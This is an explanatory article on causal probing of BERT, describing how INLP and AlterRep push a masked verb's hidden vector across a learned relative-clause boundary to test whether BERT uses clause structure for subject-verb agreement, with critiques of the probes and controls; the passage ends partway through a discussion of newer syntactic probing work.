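# Pushing relative-clause boundary representations in language models and the effect on subject-verb agreement

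## Relative clauses, verb agreement and what a model stores about a word

In the sentence "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", English grammar requires "is" rather than "are" in the blank. The choice depends on where the relative clause, a clause that modifies a noun, ends. Here the relative clause is "the officers love", and it ends just before the blank, although no word or comma marks the boundary. The missing verb therefore belongs to the main clause, whose subject is "the skater". A reader who thought the blank was inside the relative clause would treat "the officers" as the verb's subject and write "are".

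In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) used sentences of this kind to test whether BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, relies on its internal record of where the relative clause ends when it fills the blank. They altered that record for the missing verb and measured how the model's preference between "is" and "are" changed.

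### Agreement and attractors

Number agreement in English is the rule that a present-tense verb is singular or plural to match its subject, as in "the key is on the table" and "the keys are on the table". The rule holds at any distance, so in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" the verb agrees with "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, point out that any number of words can come between subject and verb, so a procedure that looks back over a fixed number of words will fail on some sentences.

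Cruder procedures still do well on ordinary text. When Linzen and colleagues gave a small neural network only the nouns that preceded each verb in Wikipedia sentences, it got the verb's number right about 95% of the time. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned grammar. Better evidence comes from sentences with an attractor, a noun between subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's, such as "officers" in the skater sentence.

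Attractors cause agreement errors in people too. Speakers produce a plural verb more often when asked to complete "The key to the cabinets" than "The key to the cabinet", a pattern reviewed in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*. A noun outside a relative clause can also affect the verb inside it. *Number Attraction in Pronoun Production* gives the example "The cabinets that the key open are on the second floor", where "open" wrongly agrees with "cabinets" instead of "key".

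### Five kinds of relative clause

The noun that a relative clause modifies is its head noun. In all the test sentences that matter here, the head noun is also the subject of the main clause, so it has a role in both clauses. In "The books that my cousin likes were interesting", "books" is the subject of "were" and is also understood as the object of "likes", but it appears only once. Linguists say that the relative clause contains a gap where the noun would otherwise be, in this case after "likes".

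English relative clauses differ in where the gap falls and in how much the speaker leaves out. Ravfogel and colleagues took five types from Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), who had written sentence templates for each in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*. The examples below are theirs, slightly shortened, with the relative clause in italics.

| Type | Example | What the gap is |
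|---|---|---|
| Object, with "that" | The conspiracy *that the employee welcomed* divided the country. | Object of "welcomed" |
| Object, without "that" | The conspiracy *the employee welcomed* divided the country. | Object of "welcomed" |
| Passive, with "that was" | The conspiracy *that was welcomed by the employee* divided the country. | Subject of "was welcomed" |
| Passive, without "that was" | The conspiracy *welcomed by the employee* divided the country. | Subject of "welcomed" |
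| Active subject | The employee *that welcomed the conspiracy* searched the buildings. | Subject of "welcomed" |

The skater sentence belongs to the second type. Linguists call the two shortened forms reduced relative clauses.

In every row, the main verb agrees with the head noun, regardless of the words in italics. The verb inside the clause may agree with a different noun. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, use the sentence "The farmer that the parents love swims", where the plural "love" agrees with "parents" and the singular "swims" agrees with "farmer". In an object clause like this one, knowing whether a verb is inside or outside the clause is enough to determine which noun it should match.

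Strictly, English grammar predicts that a verb wrongly treated as inside the relative clause would change its number only in the two object types, not in the other three. In "The officers that love the skater are happy", the subject of the relative clause is a gap that stands for "officers", so a verb would be plural whether it was inside or outside the clause. The same holds for "that was welcomed", where "was" takes its number from the head noun. Ravfogel and colleagues nevertheless predict more errors for all five types, assuming that a verb treated as inside the clause will agree with whatever noun is there ("skater" in the first example). This is a reasonable guess about how a neural network might go wrong, but it is too strong as a statement of English grammar, and that affects how to interpret any result averaged over the five types.

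Relative clauses are also hard for neural networks, and Linzen and colleagues give three reasons. The clause usually contains a verb that agrees with the attractor, which reinforces the wrong number. The attractor is often a subject itself, so the rule "agree with the latest subject" also fails. And the clause may begin without a word such as "that" to mark it. Their 2016 network was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time, trained specifically to predict a verb's number. With one attractor, its error rate was 3.2% when there was no relative clause, 9.9% when there was a relative clause with an introductory word, and 25% when the clause had no such word.

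### How BERT fills a blank

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that turns a sentence into lists of numbers and revises those lists in stages. The network first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000. A special token replaces any word the model has to predict. Each token then receives a list of numbers based on its identity and position. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, the list has 768 entries.

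BERT then processes these lists through twelve layers. Each layer recalculates every token's list using information from the lists of all the other tokens, in proportions that the network computes anew for each sentence. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden vector. After the last layer, BERT converts the hidden vector at the blank into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, including "is" and "are".

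At first, the vector for a missing verb contains nothing about skaters or officers, only that there is a blank at, say, the sixth position. Any information it later holds about the subject's number or the end of the relative clause must have come from the other tokens through the layers. The vector can therefore hold different information at layer 3 than at layer 7, so it makes sense for researchers to ask what it holds at each layer.

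BERT learned to do this from about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. The training procedure picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and adjusted the network's parameters to restore the originals. Nobody labelled clauses or subjects for it. Since the hidden words could be anywhere, BERT learned to use the text on both sides of a blank. A left-to-right model such as GPT predicts each word from the preceding words alone, so it would have to choose the skater's verb without seeing "happy".

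Words after the blank can reveal whether the verb should be singular or plural. If "friends" follows, "are" is more likely than "is", whatever the subject. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, left "is" and "are" out of his tests on natural text for this reason. Sentences built on the skater pattern avoid the problem because English adjectives like "happy" are not marked for number. Later studies otherwise adopted Goldberg's procedure, which gives BERT the whole sentence with the verb masked and compares its scores for the correct and incorrect forms.

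He applied it to the sentences that Marvin and Linzen had constructed to test an LSTM and human volunteers. The volunteers saw both versions of a sentence and picked the more acceptable one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Verb tested | LSTM | People | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb, after an object clause with "that" | 50% | 85% | 89% |
| Main verb, after an object clause without "that" | 52% | 82% | 86% |
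| Main verb, after an active subject clause | 56% | 88% | 84% |
| Verb inside an object clause with "that" | 84% | 78% | 95% |
| Verb inside an object clause without "that" | 71% | 79% | 79% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because Goldberg had to drop some sentences whose verbs were missing from BERT's vocabulary, and BERT was trained on far more text than the LSTM. Even so, the LSTM was at or barely above chance on the main verb after a relative clause, while BERT was about as accurate as people. Something in BERT's vectors lets it match the verb to the subject rather than the attractor most of the time.

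BERT may not rely on grammar alone to choose the verb. In Goldberg's tests, BERT-base chose correctly in 97% of natural Wikipedia sentences with one attractor. When he swapped the content words at random, so that the sentences were grammatical but meaningless, accuracy with one attractor fell to 81%. He had only 63 such pairs, and accuracy without any attractor was hardly better at 84%, so his data did not show that attractors caused the errors. *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) controlled the constructions more closely and found that attractors do mislead BERT when the sentence makes no sense. The skater sentences are all meaningful, so BERT could be getting some help from what skaters and officers usually do.

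BERT is old and very small by current standards. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and BERT-large has 340 million. BERT-base has 144 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, compared with 9,216 in GPT-3, which itself dates from 2020. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, attributes the many studies of BERT to its "wide availability". Its small size also makes it practical for this kind of experiment. Ravfogel and colleagues used 1,750 sentences for each clause type and altered one layer at a time, in two directions, which required about 210,000 runs for BERT-base alone.

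### Reading a vector, and knowing whether the model reads it

No single one of the 768 numbers in a hidden vector means "inside a relative clause". To find out whether the vector as a whole holds that information, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of a word from its hidden vector. They train it on many vectors for words already labeled as inside or outside a relative clause. For example, "book" is inside one in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and outside one in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". They then measure the probe's accuracy on new vectors.

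A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. It has one weight for each entry of the vector, multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the products:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈

Here h stands for the entries of the hidden vector and w for the weights. A positive score means "inside" and a negative score means "outside". Many probes also add a constant, which changes nothing essential. The vectors that score exactly zero make up the decision boundary. If each word had only two numbers, we could draw the words as dots on paper and the boundary as a straight line between two groups. With three numbers the boundary is a flat plane, and researchers also call it a plane in the 768-dimensional case. Training the probe amounts to tilting this plane until as many words as possible are on the correct side.

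Many researchers prefer linear probes because their simplicity limits what they can compute. A more complex classifier might memorise its examples or work out the answer from other information, and its success would then reflect the classifier more than the vector. Millière notes that this preference is disputed, since a simple probe can miss information that the vector contains.

A more serious limit of all probes is that good accuracy shows that information is encoded, meaning that a classifier can read it off the vector, but not that BERT uses it. The later layers may not use the direction that the probe found. The clause boundary might be recoverable from a verb's vector because BERT needs it to pick the right number, or because it is a by-product of something else, such as a record of which words stand nearby. The probe would score the same in both cases. Ravfogel and colleagues found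 the boundary with over 90% probe accuracy in every layer above the input, yet only changes to the middle layers had the predicted effect on the verb.

Only an intervention can separate the two. One has to change what the vector encodes, run the remaining layers as usual, and see which word the model predicts. In the skater sentence, this means changing the vector of the masked verb so that probes place it inside the relative clause. If BERT uses the boundary as English grammar requires, probability should move from "is" to "are", the form a verb inside the clause would take. In "The skater the officer loves [MASK] happy" both nouns are singular, so the same change should not affect the verb's number. If "are" became more likely there too, the more likely explanation would be that the intervention had damaged the vector's record of number.

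## How a vector is moved across the boundary

Pushing the masked verb of the skater sentence into the relative clause first requires finding the part of its hidden vector that records the clause boundary. The weights of a linear probe define a candidate direction. Moving the vector along that direction changes the probe's score, while moving it at right angles does not.

A single direction seldom captures every difference between words inside and outside a clause, because a probe may need only some of those differences to tell the two groups apart. If researchers delete the first probe's direction from all the vectors, a new probe trained on what remains can often still separate the groups. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a new probe and deleted its direction many times over. They designed this procedure, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP),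 for fairness. They wanted to remove gender from vectors so that a classifier could not use it, for instance in hiring. The relative-clause study of 2021 used INLP to find directions to alter.

### Collecting the directions

INLP works in rounds:

1. Train a linear probe to separate words inside a relative clause from words outside one. Scale its weights so that the list has length one, and call the result w₁.
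2. For every training vector h, compute w₁·h and subtract that multiple of w₁ from h.
3. Train a new probe on the reduced vectors, call its scaled weights w₂, and subtract that direction too.
4. Continue for m rounds.

Here w₁ and w₂ are lists of weights, one list per probe, and w₁·h is the weighted sum that gives the first probe's score. Because w₁ has length one, this score is also the distance that h extends along w₁, negative if h extends the opposite way. After step 2, every vector scores exactly zero on the first probe. The method takes its name from the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors that score zero on it.

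The directions w₁, w₂ and so on are at right angles to each other, so the product of any two is zero. The argument in *Null It Out* is that training starts with all weights at zero, and each step adds a multiple of some training vector to them. In the second round every training vector is already at right angles to w₁, so w₂, which is a sum of multiples of those vectors, is too. The same reasoning covers later rounds. It assumes that training starts from zero and uses a standard (convex) measure of error. If these assumptions fail, INLP can still delete the directions correctly, because Ravfogel and colleagues compute the combined deletion with a formula that does not need right angles. Moving a vector across the boundary does need them, as the proof below shows.

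With few rounds, INLP may miss some of the information about the clause boundary, but 768 rounds on BERT-base would return the entire space, including everything BERT encodes about the word. The relative-clause study used eight rounds. The directions INLP found in those rounds span what we call the boundary subspace.

INLP removes only information that linear probes can find. In one test in *Null It Out*, 35 rounds of INLP on a set of word vectors cut a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%. A small non-linear network trained on the same reduced vectors still reached 85.0%. BERT's layers are also non-linear, so they could in principle use information about the clause boundary that INLP doesn't remove.

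### The two pushes

AlterRep, the method that Ravfogel and colleagues built on INLP for the relative-clause study, keeps the directions and changes the vector's position along them. It first splits the hidden vector into a part inside the boundary subspace and a remainder r:

h = r + c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₘwₘ, where cᵢ = wᵢ·h

Each component cᵢ is the score of one probe, positive for "inside" and negative for "outside". The inward push makes every component positive and the outward push makes every component negative. Both multiply the size of the components by a positive number α, the push strength:

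inward: r + α(|c₁|w₁ + |c₂|w₂ + … + |cₘ|wₘ)

outward: r − α(|c₁|w₁ + |c₂|w₂ + … + |cₘ|wₘ)

The vertical bars mean absolute value. The 2021 paper writes the same formulas with powers of −1 and calls the results the positive and negative counterfactuals. The pushed vector then replaces the original at one layer, and BERT's remaining layers run as usual.

After an inward push, all m probes agree that the word is inside the clause. To see why, take any one of them, say probe j, and compute its score on the pushed vector:

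wⱼ·r + α(|c₁| wⱼ·w₁ + … + |cⱼ| wⱼ·wⱼ + … + |cₘ| wⱼ·wₘ)

The first term is zero because r has no component along any of the directions. Every product of two different directions is zero because they are orthogonal, and wⱼ·wⱼ is one because wⱼ has length one. This leaves α|cⱼ|, which is positive unless cⱼ is zero. The outward push gives −α|cⱼ| by the same steps. If the directions were not orthogonal, the others would contribute to probe j's score and could outweigh its own term.

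In a small example with two directions and a single coordinate for the remainder, let h = (−0.5, 0.2, 3.0) and α = 4, the value used in the main experiments.

| Vector | Along w₁ | Along w₂ | Remainder | Reading of the two probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 | Outside; inside |
| After inward push | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 | Both inside |
| After outward push | −2.0 | −0.8 | 3.0 | Both outside |
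| After erasure | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | Neither side |

The two probes place the original vector on different sides of the boundary, but they place it on the same side after either push. The proof guarantees which side the vector ends up on, but not how far it is from the boundary. The second probe's component was small to begin with, so it is still fairly small after the push. A component of 0.01, for example, would increase to only 0.04.

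A push towards the side where a word already lies can still change its vector. Along w₁, the outward push takes −0.5 to −2.0, four times as far from the plane on the same side. This matters for the skater sentence, where the masked verb is outside the relative clause. If all the probes already classify it as outside, an outward push with α = 1 would leave its vector unchanged, while α = 4 would move it farther from each plane. For such a verb, the inward push moves each component by five times its original size (from −c to 4c), while the outward push moves it by three times (from −c to −4c). If the outward push has less effect on the verb, this smaller movement could be part of the reason.

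The push keeps the remainder of the vector fixed, and in that sense the difference between the original and pushed vectors is minimal, as Ravfogel and colleagues describe it. A shorter push could still change the probes' reading, since a component only needs to move just past zero. Keeping the remainder fixed also does not protect every other property. Suppose that in the example a probe for the subject's number has the weights (0.8, 0, 0.6), with positive scores for singular. Its score is 1.4 on the original vector, 3.4 after the inward push, and only 0.2 after the outward push. The number record shares a direction with the boundary record here, so any push along that direction also changes the number record.

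### A boundary that may miss the origin

The proof requires each decision boundary to pass through the origin, the point where every entry of the vector is zero, because it takes a probe's prediction to be the sign of w·h alone. Many probes also add a constant b to the score, which shifts the boundary away from the origin. Ravfogel and colleagues used linear support-vector machines, a type of classifier, from the programming library scikit-learn. These fit a constant by default, and they do not state whether they left this setting on.

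If the probe was trained with a constant term b, a push is no longer guaranteed to change its classification. For example, if the second probe in the example has a constant of −1, its score on the original vector is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so it classifies the word as outside. The inward push raises the component to 0.8, but the score is then −0.2, and the probe still classifies the word as outside. In general, an inward push fails for a probe with a negative constant whenever α|c| is smaller than the size of that constant, and an outward push can fail in the same way when the constant is positive. A larger α makes such failures rarer, though a very large one causes damage of its own. Erasure avoids this problem because it sets the component to zero, so the probe's score equals b for every word and carries no information.

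A simple fix would be to reflect the vector in the actual plane, using c + b in place of c. It would also be easy to check how often the problem arises by running the full probes, including their constants, on the pushed vectors. Without that check, we know that the pushes gave the components the intended signs, but not that every probe then classified the masked verb as intended. Such failures would most likely make the measured effects too small, because some words would never have crossed the boundary.

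### Erasing a property and flipping it

Before AlterRep, the usual way to test whether a model uses a property was to delete that property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove a property from BERT's vectors and then measured how well BERT still predicted words. They reasoned that if its predictions got worse, BERT had been using the property.

Deleting any directions from a vector can do harm, so each deletion was compared with deleting the same number of random directions. BERT-base originally predicted masked words correctly 57% of the time. Removing the word's class (noun, verb and so on) took 240 directions and cut this to 33%, while removing 240 random directions left it at 55%, which is good evidence that word class matters to the prediction. Removing a word's grammatical role took so many directions that removing random ones did equal damage.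 Accuracy fell to 4.67% in both cases, so this test doesn't show whether grammatical role matters.

They also tested whether INLP had removed too much by giving the correct label back to the model, retraining the final step, and checking whether accuracy recovered. Accuracy recovered fully for word class but reached only about 20% for grammatical role.

Of the properties Elazar and colleagues tested, phrase boundaries are the closest to relative-clause boundaries. A probe could tell from BERT's last layer whether a masked word began a phrase with 86% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing this information lowered word-prediction accuracy by less than one percentage point, and erasing whether the word ended a phrase lowered it by about 1.5 points. When they erased both properties at each layer in turn, the start of a phrase mattered most at layers 5 and 7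 and the end of a phrase at layer 6, although the losses were not large. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers but make little use of them by the last.

Erasure would be an imprecise test for the skater sentence. It leaves the masked verb neither inside nor outside the relative clause, and English grammar has no rule for a verb in that position. BERT might move towards giving "is" and "are" equal probability, or it might use some other cue and predict as before. The only general prediction is that performance gets worse, which many kinds of damage would cause.

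Flipping should shift the model's verb preference in a predictable direction. In the skater sentence, an inward push should favour "are" and an outward push "is". In "The officers the skater loves [MASK] happy", the inward push should favour "is" and the outward push "are". The outward push is especially informative because it should make a model that errs more accurate, which random damage rarely does. The formulas work for any property with two values, including the number of the subject, with probes trained on that property.

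Flipping also seems to change its target more thoroughly than erasing does. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared two erasing methods, including INLP, with four flipping methods, including AlterRep, on subject number in BERT, and used separately trained probes to check each altered vector. At every layer, all the flipping methods were more complete than the erasing methods, meaning that they brought the target property closer to the intended value. This is encouraging for AlterRep, although a method that does well on number could do badly on the clause boundary.

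AlterRep still depends on the directions INLP finds, and those from later rounds may be poor. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single deletion along the line between the averages of the two groups. The single deletion hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the other relations between words less. Most of INLP's side effects came after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated amnesic probing with that single deletion and with LEACE, a formula for hiding a property from all linear classifiers with as little change as possible. Both passed controls that INLP failed. These results may not fully apply to AlterRep, because they concern erasing and because its eight rounds are far fewer than 35. But AlterRep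 multiplies every component by the same α, even when the direction relates only weakly to the clause boundary.

### What a change in the verb licenses

If the inward push makes "are" more likely in the skater sentence, that alone is weak evidence. BERT usually gives the correct form a much higher probability than the wrong one, so almost any damage to the vector would raise the wrong form's share. The evidence is much stronger if the control sentences with two singular nouns show no such change and pushes along random directions have no effect either.

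A more specific worry is that the push could leak into the number record, as the example with the weights (0.8, 0, 0.6) shows. Such a leak would favour the same verb form, say the plural, in every sentence. If the model is instead following the grammar, an inward push should favour the plural after "the skater the officers love" and the singular after "the officers the skater loves". Averages over both kinds of sentence can hide this difference, because an error rate near zero has more room to rise than to fall. Reporting results separately for singular and plural subjects would be a cleaner test.

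Some rival explanations predict the same result as the grammatical one. The directions might instead record how recently a noun has appeared, which is related to being inside a clause. Pushing a verb's vector along them might then make BERT rely on the nearest noun, which would also make "are" more likely. Elazar and colleagues warn that probes can rely on any feature that correlates with the label. Choosing the training sentences carefully reduces this risk, but the size of the effect on the verb cannot rule it out.

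With good controls, the predicted change is evidence that something in the boundary subspace at that layer affects the choice of verb, in the direction that grammar requires given the clause boundary. It does not show that BERT depends on this representation alone. The size of the change also does not measure how much the representation contributes in ordinary use, because a component at four times its normal size may have more influence than it ever has in the unmodified model.

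The word "counterfactual" slightly overstates what the experiment does. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, point out that in the standard theory of causation, a counterfactual describes how one particular case would have gone with all its chance factors held fixed. Replacing a hidden vector and observing the output is only an intervention. The distinction makes little practical difference for BERT's masked verb, because the network always gives the same output for the same vectors.

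Their other objection is stronger here. A probe learns its own boundary, which may not match how the model uses the property. They propose skipping the probe and moving the hidden vector in whichever direction most increases the model's preference for, say, "are" over "is". This works well for controlling the output, but it would not help answer the skater question, because a push chosen to produce "are" will do so whether or not clause boundaries are involved. Using a probe ties the intervention to the clause, though the probe's boundary may be misaligned with the model's.

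If the verb does not change, BERT may not use the clause boundary at that layer, or it may use a non-linear encoding of the boundary or directions that INLP did not find. It may also use the boundary as recorded in other words. AlterRep alters only the masked verb's vector, and later layers can rebuild the information from the words around it. Elazar and colleagues found this kind of rebuilding for word class in sentences without masks. After they erased word class from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, whereas erasing it from the upper layers reduced accuracy by 17 to 46 points. For masked words the pattern reversed, and erasure at low layers was harder to undo, so the effects of early interventions can persist. Ravfogel and colleagues treat a positive result as evidence of a causal role but advise caution about negative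 ones, so the lack of an effect at a layer does not show that clause structure is irrelevant there.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Machine-learning researchers often call any hidden vector a "representation", but philosophers of cognitive science use stricter criteria. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes three of their criteria and proposes an experiment for each.

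The hidden vectors must carry information about the property, and the system must use that information for its task. A probe can establish the first if it succeeds on words it was not trained on. To test the second, Harding proposes reducing the information while leaving other properties unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model puts 99% of its probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If an intervention meant to remove number information produces an even split, the model was probably using number. If it instead produces 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", the output is worse, but number information has survived and the intervention must have disturbed something else.

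A vector must also be able to misrepresent the property. Information alone cannot be wrong in this sense, since a probe's accuracy only measures how closely vectors and labels correspond. A vector misrepresents the clause boundary if BERT's later layers treat the verb as inside the clause when it is outside. The test is to correct the vector and see whether the output improves. Harding values this condition because it lets researchers explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions very similar to information and use but drops misrepresentation, arguing that representing or misrepresenting a property does not by itself explain success or failure.

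In Harding's scheme, INLP approximates an intervention that reduces information about a property, and AlterRep approximates one that changes the property's value. An ideal intervention would work for every plausible way later layers could read the property and would leave all other properties approximately unchanged. Both methods fall short of this. AlterRep is guaranteed to work for at most the probes that INLP trained, and it can also shift a number probe's output, as the example showed. Harding treats such shortfalls as matters of degree, so an experiment supports a claim about representation more strongly the closer its intervention comes to the ideal.

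Suppose BERT wrongly assigns "are" a higher probability than "is" in the skater sentence. One possible cause is that its vector for the masked verb represents the blank as inside the relative clause, in which case an outward push should restore "is". Ravfogel and colleagues applied outward pushes to sentences that BERT had got wrong, but a push corrects a misrepresentation only if it changes the probes' classification of the vector from inside to outside. If the probes already classified the masked verb as outside before the push, the vector represented its position correctly, and the push helped by strengthening that representation, which some other cue had outweighed. The paper does not report how the probes classified those verbs before the push, so its results cannot distinguish the two cases.

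## What probes can read about clause boundaries

Ravfogel and colleagues trained the probes used to find the boundary directions on sentences they generated from Prasad and colleagues' templates, which use 223 verbs, 164 nouns, 78 adjectives and 24 adverbs. Many of the adjectives and adverbs are optional, so the sentences vary in length and the same template slot can fall at different positions.

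Ravfogel and colleagues took 4,800 sentences from each of seven templates. Five templates produce the five types of relative clause. The other two produce control sentences with almost the same words but no relative clause. These use coordination, in which "and" joins two verbs that share a subject.

### One word with two labels

The control for "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" is "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so "book" counts as inside the relative clause in the first sentence and outside it in the second. Other outside examples, such as "cousin", came from the rest of the first sentence. A probe therefore can't succeed by memorising that "book" is an inside word, or by detecting that the sentence has a relative clause.

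The controls match the words better than they match the grammatical roles. The table compares the noun inside each type of clause with the same noun in the control sentence.

| Clause type | Noun inside the clause | Same noun in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Object, with or without "that" | "employee", subject of "welcomed" | Object of "welcomed" |
| Passive, with or without "that was" | "employee", after "by" | Object of "welcomed" |
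| Active subject | "conspiracy", object of "welcomed" | Object of "welcomed" |

Only the active subject type keeps the noun's role constant. For the other four types, a probe could partly rely on whether the noun is an object. Those four also share a control template that often produces nonsense, because it makes the noun that was welcomed the one that welcomes. Prasad and colleagues give the example "The equation reviewed the physicists and challenged the method." This implausibility could help a probe recognise the control sentences.

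The word "and" is an even simpler cue. Suppose a probe adds 1 to a word's score if the word is near the middle of the sentence and subtracts 1 if the sentence contains "and". Words in the middle of a relative-clause sentence score 1, words at its edges score 0, and words in a control sentence score 0 or −1. A cut-off at 0.5 separates words inside the relative clause from those outside it fairly well, without using any information about clauses. The optional adjectives and adverbs make position a less reliable cue but don't remove it. BERT's first layer can already pass information about "and" to every other word.

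But this shortcut would not explain a selective effect on the verb. If the directions only encoded "middle of a sentence without 'and'", pushing the masked verb's representation along them should not make BERT more likely to predict "are" after "the skater the officers love".

Distance from the subject is a more serious alternative explanation. In "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country", the inside verb directly follows its subject and the outside verb does not. In the control, "welcomed" also follows its subject but counts as outside, which weakens this link. However, a verb far from its subject is always outside in these sentences, so the directions may partly encode distance. If they do, an inward push would favour agreement with the nearest noun.

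### What the past tense keeps out

The training sentences used only past-tense verbs. "Liked" has the same form after "cousin" and "cousins", whereas "likes" and "like" show the subject's number. With present-tense verbs, any chance imbalance between singular and plural inside the clause could have led the probes to rely on number.

The precaution has a gap that the paper does not discuss. "Be" is the only English verb that shows number in the past tense, and the passive clauses with "that was" contain it. Since the templates allow plural nouns, that set would include "were" as well as "was". The other four sets don't have this problem, but their nouns are still visibly singular or plural, and BERT's vector for "liked" may encode the subject's number even though the word doesn't show it. The past tense makes contamination by number less likely, but only a separate number probe on the pushed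 vectors could rule it out.

Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, showed how much surface regularity the templates contain. After a little extra training on one sentence type, Prasad and colleagues' LSTMs had predicted new sentences of that type better, suggesting that the networks grouped sentences by structure. Kodner and Gupta obtained the same pattern for six of the seven types with a model that only counts sequences of up to four words, and also for six of the seven with LSTMs whose extra training sentences had shuffled words. Both effects were smaller than the original, but neither model could have learned the clause structure from its extra training.

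Their result does not apply directly to the BERT probes, because "book" appears there with both labels and a probe can't identify the label from the word alone. It can still use word order, since "that the" is common in object clauses and absent from the controls. A similar baseline for the inside-outside task, such as a classifier that sees only a word's immediate neighbours, would show how much of the probes' success requires information beyond those neighbours.

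### Over 90% at every layer

In BERT-base, the probes were over 90% accurate for all five clause types at all twelve layers. This figure covers only the first INLP probe at each layer. Later probes should be less accurate, so the figure doesn't measure how well all eight directions track the boundary.

The 90% score is also hard to judge because Ravfogel and colleagues do not state what share of the examples were words outside a relative clause. If it were three quarters, a classifier that always answered "outside" would score 75%.

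Probe accuracy is nearly flat across BERT's layers, so it can't show where BERT uses the boundary. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so information that enters at layer 1 can stay readable up to layer 12 even if no layer in between has used it. If accuracy had risen sharply at layer 5, we could guess where BERT works out the boundary, but not where it uses the result.

### Relative clauses from real text

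For *A Closer Look at Linguistic Knowledge in Masked Language Models*, Mosbach, Degaetano-Ortlieb and colleagues (2020) took sentences with relative clauses from American fiction instead of using templates. In some of them, they changed the word introducing the clause, for instance from "who" to "which", or left it out. This gave 48,060 sentences, half of them ungrammatical. Their probes judged whether each sentence was grammatical from the average of its word vectors, a different task from finding where a clause ends.

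The probe was right 84.6% of the time at BERT's best layer, and probes on RoBERTa and ALBERT, two later models of the same kind, scored 85.5% and 83.0%. Accuracy was above 80% at almost every layer. The results look weaker when broken down by type of change. The "simple rule" in the table accepts any sentence that contains "who", "which" or "that".

| Change to the sentence | Simple rule | BERT, input layer | BERT, best layer |
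|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| Introductory word left out | 97.6% | 98.3% | 96.0% |
| "Who" to "which" | 0% | 88.4% | 84.9% |
| "Which" to "who" | 0% | 1.7% | 47.9% |
| "Which" to "that" | 100% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| All sentences | 73.7% | 79.7% | 84.6% |

Replacing "which" with "who" produces errors that people notice easily, such as "a debate who was about wages", but the probe missed more than half of them. Mosbach and colleagues trace this to the training data, where "who" appeared in about 15,000 grammatical sentences and only 2,500 ungrammatical ones of this kind, so the probe had mostly learned to associate "who" with grammatical sentences.

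They then tried the probes on 32 handwritten sentences. BERT's probe accepted the phrase "a debate by DeGeneres who was about", apparently because a person's name stood next to "who". It also rejected some correct sentences when more than four words separated the noun from its relative clause. RoBERTa's probe did well on the sentences with a wrong "who", but its average score was also on the ungrammatical side for every group of correct sentences, so this result is weak evidence that it can detect the error.

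These are first of all failures of the probes. A probe trained on unbalanced examples can go wrong even if the vectors contain the information it needs. Mosbach and colleagues therefore also had the models fill in blanks directly. When the missing word was "which" as the subject of its clause, BERT's first guess matched the original only 2% of the time, but two linguists judged 98% of its guesses in these sentences grammatical, since "that" usually fits as well. The models' weaknesses were more often in meaning, with nouns that fit the grammar but made no sense. Models with high probing scores thus still made several kinds of errors, and only some of these concerned grammar.

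### Clause structure in newer models

Recent studies test larger models, often with a structural probe. This probe transforms the hidden vectors so that the distance between two words approximates the number of links between them in a diagram of the sentence's grammar. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Accuracy dropped by about 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a verb stood three words from its subject instead of next to it. In sentences like "The cat that the fox chases moves", the probes recovered the link between "fox" and "chases" better than the one between "cat" and "moves", which is the kind that matters for the skater's verb. The paper attributes this weakness partly to the probes' training text, in which most linked words are neighbours, so it may not be in the models.

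Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for a kind of boundary that the diagrams don't contain. Minimalism, a theory of grammar associated with Noam Chomsky, holds that sentences are built in chunks called phases, and that most of a phase is closed to further operations once it is complete. Chen and Chin wrote 1,000 sets of three questions, such as:

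- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

On their analysis, "what" crosses one phase boundary in the first question, two in the second and three in the third. The embedded subject and its verb ("him" and "eat", or "he" and "ate") are one link apart in all three questions. A probe that recovered only the diagram would therefore give the same distance between them in each question.

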